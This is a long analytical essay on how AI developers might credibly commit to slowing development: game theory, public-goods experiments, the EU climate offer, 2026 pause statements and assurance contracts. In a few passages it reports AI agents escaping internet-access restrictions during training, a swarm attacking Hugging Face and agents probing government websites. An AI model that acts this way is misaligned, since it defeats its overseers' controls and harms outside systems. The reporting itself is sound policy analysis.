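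The general result, called the commitment folk theorem, covers any game with two players and a finite number of actions. Each such game has a set of devices that can sustain any feasible average payoffs, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Using a device is voluntary. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer can secure 2 by releasing, so the devices can sustain the outcome in which both withhold and score 3.

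The proof describes how such devices could work:

1. Each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action.
2. If the two plans are identical, the devices carry out the plan. For any random draw the plan calls for, they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so that neither player can rig the draw.
3. If the plans differ, each device plays its owner's fall-back action. Here that means releasing.

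The devices can also sustain unequal agreements. Suppose the agreement lets A release alone one time in four and has both firms withhold the rest of the time. A averages 3.25 and B only 2.25, but that is still more than the 2 B would get by refusing.

With so many possible agreements, the players need a way to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to do so if they can talk first, even if the talk isn't binding. This need to match is a reason for AI developers to prefer one shared text to policies that each company writes separately.

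#### Where firms fall short of the theorem

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. Developers depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **The devices are binding.** A safety policy that a company's board can amend is not a device in this sense. A contract that a court would enforce comes closer.
- **Each device can observe the other.** Rivals can read a published policy but not the instructions that managers give their staff. Economists disagree about how much a hidden commitment can achieve.
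- **The players know each other's payoffs.** A developer may privately think that the risk of an accident is slight. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for outcomes in which no player gains by acting as if its information were different.
- **There are two players.** The result extends to larger groups if the other players can coordinate their punishment of a cheat. With five developers, four would have to do this together.

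Developers could reduce the problem of private information by sharing test results only if their rivals do the same. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which conditional disclosure allows an efficient outcome that unconditional disclosure does not.

The theorem answers the objection that voluntary promises could never support restraint in a prisoner's dilemma that firms play only once. But it assumes that binding devices exist, and real companies would find them very hard to create.

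### Finding the largest group willing to hold back

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proposes a mechanism for funding a public good, a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they contributed. Each participant names the smallest number of contributors, including itself, that would make it willing to contribute. Participants don't need to submit matching texts. The mechanism then finds the largest group in which every member's minimum is met. The members of that group contribute, and nobody else has to.

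Each participant i pledges to contribute if at least mᵢ participants, including i, contribute. The mechanism picks the largest k for which at least k participants have mᵢ ≤ k, and those participants contribute.

Suppose five developers, A through E, are deciding whether to delay training, and each counts itself in the number who delay. A will delay if at least two developers do, B and C will each delay if at least three do, D will delay only if all five do, and E will never delay.

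| Size of group | Developers willing to delay | Enough to form the group? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No |
| 2 | A | No |
| 3 | A, B, C | Yes |
| 4 | A, B, C | No |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | No |

A, B and C therefore hold back. D doesn't, because it demands a group of five and E refuses to join. If D lowers its demand to four, four developers are willing to join a group of four, so all four hold back.

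The rule avoids circularity by always selecting the largest group of developers whose conditions are all met. If A and B were the only two developers and each required two participants, counting itself, both would have to restrain development. An ordinary assurance contract sets one threshold for everyone, whereas here each participant sets its own.

#### Why a fourth developer might stay out

The mechanism doesn't give D a reason to lower its demand. Suppose each of the five developers has 10 points, which it can keep or contribute, and each contribution gives every developer 6 points. If only A, B and C contribute, D keeps its 10 points and receives 18, for a total of 28. If D joined them, it would have 24, so it is better off as a free rider.

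A, B and C could respond by raising their demands to 4. The group would then collapse without D, leaving every developer with 10 points, so D would do better to join and get 24. But if D still refuses, the other three fall from 18 points each to 10.

In *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015), any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than if no one contributed can be an equilibrium, including the one in which nobody contributes. If all five developers answer "never", none of them can do better by changing its answer alone.

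The case for expecting something better depends on what Reischmann calls unexploitable demands. A demand is exploitable if the participant making it could end up still contributing but worse off than now. With three developers holding back, A's demand of 2 is exploitable. If C withdrew and B lowered its demand to 2, A would have to keep holding back with only B, and A's score would fall from 18 to 12. A can prevent this by raising its demand to 3, which doesn't lower its current score.

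Outsiders D and E, if both are open to joining, can also safely demand 5 each, since neither will have to contribute unless everyone does. Once both do, all five contribute and score 30, more than D's 28 as a free rider. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if participants keep adjusting their demands in ways that are unexploitable and don't make them immediately worse off, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

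An efficient outcome can still include free riders. If E really will never join, the outcome where A, B and C hold back and D free-rides is efficient, because D would lose 4 points by joining. The mechanism therefore protects developers that are willing to hold back together, but it may not bring in the developer whose restraint matters most.

### Experiments with conditional promises

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how many people are willing to match what others give. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing it cost the giver 0.6 tokens but returned 1.6 to the group.

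The students filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined what that person actually gave, so the answers could cost real money. The students played the game only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

Half of the 44 students gave more when others gave more. Most of these students tended to give somewhat less than the others had, and only four matched them exactly. About 30 percent of the students gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. In a Russian replication, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators, but the other participants were split differently among the remaining types.

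Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that contributions would keep falling if people who only partly match others' contributions played repeatedly. For example, if everyone gave 90 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall to about 35 percent of their starting level after ten rounds. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) concludes that imperfect matching does drive the decline that experimenters usually observe. If developers informally copied each other's restraint, but each did slightly less than the others had, very little restraint could remain even though most of them were willing to reciprocate.

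#### Testing the conditional contribution mechanism

A binding rule might prevent that decline. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the conditional mechanism on 195 people, mostly students, in Heidelberg. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds, with the payoffs used above. In some groups, each player stated how many others had to contribute before they would contribute too. In the rest, players chose whether to contribute without setting a condition.

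| Average contribution rate, last ten rounds | Conditional mechanism | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits and knows the others' payoffs | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit, and payoffs are private | 81% | 53% |

The second row covers only players who stood to benefit. Each player had a 20 percent chance of being someone who gained nothing from contributions, and nearly all of those players refused to contribute.

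When everyone knew the payoffs, contribution rates were similar under both rules in early rounds and higher under the conditional mechanism only in later ones. When payoffs were private, contributions under the conditional mechanism also dropped sharply near the end of the game, partly because some groups had not reached a stable arrangement.

The results support the prediction about where groups end up more than the theory of how they get there. Fourteen of the 20 groups that used the mechanism settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. But only about half of the players' choices met the theory's conditions. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) also finds that conditional commitments made through a mediator can increase contributions.

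#### When a leader makes the promise

*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) studies groups of one leader and three followers in which the leader can make a conditional promise. It finds that such a promise may increase contributions if it is credible and if carrying it out would substantially affect the followers' welfare. However, each factor had a significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

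When a leading AI developer offers to pause if its rivals do, the rivals may see the offer as self-serving, even if it is sincere, because a joint pause could keep the developer ahead. The offer would probably be more persuasive if the developer gave up some of that advantage, for example by accepting a longer delay than the others.

#### From students to companies

These experiments can show whether people understand a rule and whether it helps them coordinate when the incentives are known. They are much weaker evidence about how companies would behave. Reischmann's participants earned €11.55 on average, whereas a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars in revenue by waiting. Some students also give because they care about fairness, which may influence executives less because they answer to investors.

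Reischmann's experiment also removed the hardest parts of the problem. A computer carried out the players' conditional promises, so nobody could cheat, and players could correct a poor choice in the next round. Developers may face only a handful of comparable decisions, and an agreement that takes ten attempts to work could come too late. But companies can hire experts to analyse the rules and can negotiate before they commit, which might help them reach a good arrangement sooner than anonymous students do.

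### The European Union's conditional climate offer

Governments have tried conditional promises with much higher stakes. In 2009 the European Union set a target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. It offered to raise the target to 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

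The Copenhagen climate summit that December ended without a binding treaty, and countries put forward voluntary targets instead. The EU did not consider its conditions met, so it never moved to the 30 percent target.

The word "comparable" was open to interpretation. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level, or only about 4 percent from their 1990 level. The EU's existing target was a 20 percent cut from 1990, or only about 14 percent from 2005. The American offer could therefore look far weaker than the EU's target or slightly stronger, depending on the base year. Countries could also disagree over how much to allow for wealth, past emissions and the cost of making cuts.

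A vague condition weakens an offer because other parties can't tell what would satisfy it. In the assurance game described earlier, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will do the same. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B will accept its restraint as "comparable", A should release, even if B intends to keep its word. A vague condition also makes it easy for the party making the offer to avoid acting on it, because that party can take credit for being willing to do more and later decide that nobody else did enough.

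A clearer condition would not necessarily have been enough. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (Underdal, Hovi and colleagues, 2012) examines whether a conditional commitment by a major actor such as the EU could induce the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. It considers how one actor's cuts affect the others' costs, and how domestic politics limits what the EU and the United States will contribute. Even a precise offer has little effect if the other side gains too little from it or can't win support at home for its own part.

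Conditional promises may also be less persuasive to foreign audiences than unconditional ones. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. Only unconditional pledges increased public support in other countries for ambitious climate policy. They conclude that conditional commitments are better suited to winning support at home than to securing more ambitious international agreements. The experiments measured public opinion rather than what governments did, and rival companies may care more about whether a promise protects them than about whether it seems generous.

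## Offers AI developers made one another in 2026

Between June and December 2026, frontier developers and their employees made public statements about slowing AI development. Some were offers of restraint if rivals also held back. In others, a company announced what it would do regardless of its rivals, or asked governments to slow all developers at once. Rivals can rely on some of these statements much more than on others.

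| Statement | Who is bound | Condition | How long | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to slow or pause (4 June) | Nobody firmly | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same | Open | Open |
| Staff letter to the US government (28 July) | Nobody | None | Open | The government, if it acts |
| Outside evaluators inside the company (12 September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None | As long as each company chooses | Each company decides how much access to give |
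| Slower progress across the industry (12 September) | Nobody yet | Developers coordinate | Open | Open |
| White House accord (29 September) | Six companies, voluntarily | None reported | As long as each company chooses | Outside auditors |
| Delayed training run (30 November) | Anthropic | Its own standards for security and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next (30 November) | Anthropic | The model advances the frontier | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
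| Limits on superintelligence (30 November) | Nobody yet | Developers agree on thresholds and safeguards | Open | Open |

### Anthropic's offer and the staff letter

On 4 June, Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", which called the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous. The report said the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This is the closest any developer came in 2026 to a pledge conditional on rivals' actions. But it was an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic remained free to decide later which companies counted as near the frontier, how long to wait and what evidence it would accept.

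The offer also had the circularity described in the previous section. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made identical offers, all three companies could have continued as before without breaking their promises.

AI staff avoided that problem by addressing their letter to the government. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the United States for tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appears to be the petition mentioned earlier. It put no duty on any employer, but it did show executives that a slowdown would have some support among their own researchers, whom they can't easily replace.

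### The essay of 12 September and the replies

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

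He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step required other companies to take part, and Amodei thought some forms of it would need government support because of legal obstacles. He was not offering to pause, although headlines described his essay as a call to hit the brakes. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that.

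The replies came the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Neither man appears to have said in his post what his company would do differently, or when.

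According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called one part of the plan, embedded evaluators, a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord brought in companies that had been vague on 12 September, but a signatory could adopt the controls and satisfy its auditor without slowing the training of its next model.

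### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of the announcement, from Amodei's second essay. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

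He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is about half its lead.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

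Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Together, these measures affected training, internal use and release. None of them depended on what a rival did, and Anthropic alone could decide when to end each one.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training any future model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company regards this as an experiment and a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

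The 14-day wait is short. If a developer produces a frontier model every 120 days, and each model speeds up work on the next as soon as it is ready, the wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 percent, and probably by less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which could lengthen the cycle by up to 50 to 75 percent. The difference is a fair measure of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

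Most of Amodei's (2026) essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concerned legislation. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, under the last element, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would not need to trust one another's promises under such a law, but passing it would take much longer than making a promise.

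### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first would have developers accept limits on how smart it becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

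OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asked the other leading developers to make the same commitment. In September, it had imposed a pause on itself, halting the training and testing of its most capable models. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, under which a careful company would not fall behind its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar argument eight days earlier, when he asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold.

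OpenAI asked for an agreement, with most of the terms still to be written. It suggested a metric to start from but set no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. In a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and added that the details would matter a lot.

A company can sincerely endorse such a principle without knowing whether it is already violating it. If one developer thinks the first threshold is close and another thinks it is two years away, both can sign today, but only the first will slow down.

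### Whether any offer changed what a rival did

The evaluator promise is the clearest case of one company's statement changing another's. Anthropic made it on the morning of 12 September, or near enough, and OpenAI had matched it by the end of the day. The effects outlasted the day, too. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and by early December OpenAI had announced what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of" them. (Neither company has given quite the access that the original promise suggested.)

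The pause offer produced nothing comparable. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models in September, soon after Amodei's essay, but press reports attributed the pause to the behavior of OpenAI's own systems. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs, which had slipped past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

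Meanwhile, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and further models on 9 November. Mowshowitz records in *AI #195* that by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released two new models. Nobody had promised to withhold a model, but these launches suggest that the agreement of 12 September made little difference to the companies' product schedules.

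Several differences between the two offers help explain the contrast.

Anthropic acted first on evaluators, so OpenAI could respond to something definite. In June, Anthropic had only described what it would do second.

A company that admitted evaluators also stood to lose much less if no other company followed. In the two-firm game described earlier, a developer that held back alone lost 2 points. If a company that admitted evaluators alone lost 0.1 points, through staff time and exposed secrets, going first would risk one-twentieth as much as it would in a pause.

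Finally, anyone could see whether OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, and a refusal would have been awkward on a day when its main rival had just agreed. By contrast, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down.

#### Amodei's theory of copying

Amodei calls his explanation for why companies copy unilateral steps the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

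This method would work well for evaluators, safety research and published risk reports, which a company can adopt without falling behind. It seems less likely to work for a long delay. If a rival lost three researchers over a six-week pause by Anthropic, it would have to weigh that loss against six weeks of progress. Amodei also concedes that the method works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

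The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also worries that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they expect the company to like, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts talent. He adds that if Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, drawing others into both races is a bad bargain.

Rivals may also have influenced each other without making any offer. Anthropic had decided on its delay by late October, a few weeks after OpenAI stopped its most advanced training. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount because of its safety problems. Whatever Anthropic's motive, delaying then put it at less of a competitive disadvantage than delaying in August would have. The two largest American developers each held back for part of the same autumn without signing an agreement. This kind of restraint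 is fragile because either developer could resume without breaking its word.

### An offer that never has to be kept

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a slowdown that applies only if every rival joins is "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Its author first made this objection to Anthropic's June statement.

Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If five rivals must all join and each is independently 80 percent likely to do so, the chance that all five join is only about 33 percent. A company could therefore get credit for announcing such an offer while being fairly confident that it would never have to honour it.

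Defenders of conditional offers can reply that such offers show who would take part. Executives may all privately favour a slowdown while each believes that the others would refuse. Once several have said publicly that they would agree to one if others did, somebody can draft an agreement for them to sign. The conditional contribution mechanism described in the previous section needs this information.

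An offer to pause is stronger evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose OpenAI initially sees a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would pause if everyone else did. A sincere company would certainly make the offer. If an insincere one would make it 80 percent of the time, because it has nothing to lose by doing so, hearing the offer should raise OpenAI's estimate only to 56 percent. If an insincere company would make it 20 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 83 percent. Only the second figure exceeds the 80 percent threshold in the earlier assurance game.

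An insincere company would hesitate to make an offer it might have to carry out. It would run that risk if the offer named three rivals, a starting date, a duration and an outside judge, because the rivals could accept the next day. Anthropic's statement in June had none of these terms. The objection that an insincere company could make the same offer therefore applies to Anthropic's statement, but a more specific offer could avoid it.

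The same post finds the opposite fault with the November delay. Anthropic no longer waits for its rivals, but it alone decides when its work on security and alignment is good enough to end the delay.

### Would they back a pause that everyone joined?

The writer Scott Alexander has asked executives to say whether they would support a pause if all the relevant developers took part. The question separates what a company wants from what it thinks is achievable. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz likewise recommends asking first whether you would ideally want to pause, and only then how to do it.

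Mowshowitz put Alexander's request to Amodei after the November essay. He argues that if Amodei believes an indefinite pause would be desirable provided everyone joined, Amodei should say so. If Amodei would oppose a pause even on that condition, he should, in Mowshowitz's view, say that his other objections are enough by themselves.

In his essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Only the first reason depends on who else pauses, which suggests that he would reject a complete pause even if China joined. Mowshowitz presumes the same.

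That is hard to reconcile with the preference for a joint pause that Amodei expressed in January, and with the June statement. He may have meant a shorter pause on those occasions. A company can want six months to fix its safety problems and refuse to stop indefinitely without contradicting itself. But a rival reading all three statements could not be very confident about what Anthropic would accept.

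Hassabis's "I think so", also from January, is still the most direct answer from any chief executive. Altman and Musk do not appear to have answered directly. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but that preference depends on whether people stay in control, so it leaves open what the company would do if its rivals stopped.

A clear yes from every developer would rule out deadlock, but it would be consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so it would not show whether a developer would keep its word once its rivals had stopped. Asking "would you continue if you knew that everyone else had paused and could not see you?" would test this more directly, although no developer is likely to answer honestly.

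#### Stopping alone

Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that ideally they would stop and urge others to stop too. He grants that the two positions differ less in practice than they first appear to.

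RogerDearnaley offers a version of the reason Mowshowitz asks for. Suppose Amodei believes the chance of a good outcome is about 80 percent if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and about 60 percent if a rival does. If only Anthropic stopped, that chance would fall by up to 20 points, so it would be rational to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

Every developer can use this reasoning. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each believe that they are the safest developer, all three companies will continue, and at least two of them must be wrong. A company that reasons this way could make a conditional offer in good faith, but it might also be slow to accept anyone else's evidence that the condition had been met.

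### The dispute over sincerity

Many commentators suspected commercial motives. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, and its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before he published the second. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the analyst Carolina Milanesi argues that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's safety credibility, and that an essay of this kind reinforces that credibility. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

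Tech Trenches presents a calendar in which Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to a product launch or financing event, but admits it can't prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic releases models and raises money often enough that some of this overlap would happen by chance.

Tech Trenches has firmer evidence on legislation. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly favoured mandatory waits and wanted states to remain free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, and a member of its policy staff had already said it would revise the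 part on state law. Still, a rival trying to work out what Anthropic wants would have reason to read the draft as well as the essay.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that AI companies' warnings about AI's dangers are a ploy. He thinks they would make an incredibly dumb corporate plot. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The companies' leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

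He makes a strong case that the fear is real, but this has less bearing on whether a promise of restraint is credible. A frightened executive can still choose to race, as both firms do in the prisoner's dilemma.

#### Evidence that the delay is real

What a company gives up is better evidence than what its chief executive believes, but the record of what Anthropic gave up is mixed. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders also won't see pretraining begin. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would have given up almost nothing by pausing. Another commenter replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause this public.

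Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. Tech Trenches uses the prospectus to criticise the company, and the earlier disclosure does make the November announcement less new. But even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, and the prospectus is stronger evidence than the essay because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

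Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI put off its sale of shares, and Altman told Fortune that going public would be "ill-advised" given everything that was happening with safety. The delay fits poorly with the theory that AI developers issue safety warnings to sell stock.

Investors do not seem to have treated Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. Its shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay. However, an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. If shareholders do reward caution, a six-week delay is weaker proof of sacrifice than Amodei suggests, but it would also be easier for him to repeat and for a rival to copy.

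## Pledges that take effect once enough developers sign

Anthropic's offer of June 2026, to slow down if other developers near the frontier did the same, left open how many rivals would have to join. An assurance contract settles that with a count. For an agreement to delay training, it would work in four steps:

1. Someone drafts a single text that fixes the restraint (say, no training run above a certain size for six months), the activation threshold and a deadline.
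2. Each developer decides whether to sign.
3. A third party counts the signatures at the deadline.
4. If the count reaches the threshold, the contract binds everyone who signed. If it doesn't, the contract lapses and nobody has to hold back.

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter apply the same rule to money, and collect pledges only if a project reaches its target.

### Wasted effort and free riding

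*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike before a flood. A resident has two reasons to stay at home. The river will overflow anyway and the work will be wasted if too few neighbours turn up, and the dike will protect everyone, including those who stayed at home, if enough do. The first reason is the assurance problem and the second is free riding, a distinction Tabarrok credits to the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz.

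In Tabarrok's example, residents can work together to prevent a flood. A resident who works while the others stay at home loses 100. If the others work, a resident gains 900 by joining them and 950 by staying at home. The mayor can remove the risk of losing 100 by announcing that work will begin only if enough people come to the town hall. That solves the assurance problem, but a selfish resident still prefers 950 to 900 and stays away. If the mayor instead announces that work will begin only if everyone comes, a resident who stays away causes the flood and can no longer gain 950.

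A contract among AI developers has the same two parts. If too few developers sign, the contract releases all signers, so no developer has to hold back almost alone. Only a high threshold counters the temptation to stay out of the contract.

### An example with five developers

Suppose developers A to E are each about to train a more dangerous model. Delaying takes 3 points off a developer's score, and the safety benefit of each delay adds 1 point to all five scores, including that of the developer that delays. If all five delay, each scores 5 − 3 = 2. But whatever the others do, a developer that carries on avoids losing 3 points and gives up only 1. Without a contract, all five carry on and score 0.

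The table shows what one developer scores under a contract, depending on how many of the other four sign.

| Others that sign | Threshold of five: sign | Threshold of five: refuse | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These scores assume that every signer complies. Once the contract is active, a signer that secretly keeps training still saves 3 and loses 1, as it would without a contract. The contract gives developers a reason to sign, but it needs a penalty, such as a forfeited bond, to give them a reason to comply.

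#### When all five must sign

With a threshold of five, signing is never worse than refusing. If the other four sign, a developer scores 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of them refuses, the contract does not take effect and the developer scores 0 either way.

The outcome in which nobody signs is also stable, because one signature changes nothing when the other four are missing. The five developers can sign or refuse in 32 combinations. Of these, 27 are stable, but only one leads to any delay. For a group of 25, Tabarrok counts over 33 million stable combinations.

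There is a good argument for expecting the outcome in which enough developers sign. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a group deciding whether to pay for a streetlight. Each member offers any amount, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its price and returns the money otherwise. They rule out choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and outcomes that would no longer hold if people occasionally made mistakes. In every remaining outcome, the group buys the light whenever it is worth the price. The same reasoning favours signing for the five developers, because refusing can lose a developer the 2 points and can never gain it anything.

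This argument depends on signing being free. If signing instead lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, through legal fees and executives' time, it is worthwhile only if the developer sees more than a 5 percent chance that all four others will sign. That requires each of them to be about 47 percent likely to sign. If signing lowers the payoff by a full point, perhaps because investors dislike the news, each rival must be about 84 percent likely to sign. A developer will refuse if it doubts that its rivals will sign, and its rivals, who can predict this, will refuse too.

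Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else. They acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption and that, without it, people may offer less and gamble that others will make up the difference.

Their result holds because a slightly smaller offer can leave the group with no light at all. If the group could buy slightly less light for slightly less money, each member would offer a little less. Similarly, if a contract let each developer choose the length of its own delay, each would choose a slightly shorter one, so a fixed six months for everyone is safer.

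#### When four are enough

A threshold of five lets any one developer block the agreement, while a threshold of four lets it take effect despite one refusal. If exactly four sign, each of them scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the outsider scores 4. No signer wants to leave, because the contract would lapse and the signer's score would fall to 0. The outsider doesn't want to join, because its score would fall to 2.

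Each of the five developers would prefer to stay out while the other four sign. If they can't agree on which one stays out, each may gamble on the other four signing. Signing and staying out are equally attractive to each developer when the others each sign with a probability of two-thirds. If all five sign at that rate, at least four sign only 46 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold can therefore make an agreement less likely.

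A threshold of three would be pointless here. Three signers would each score 3 − 3 = 0, no better than having no contract.

### Paying signers if the contract fails

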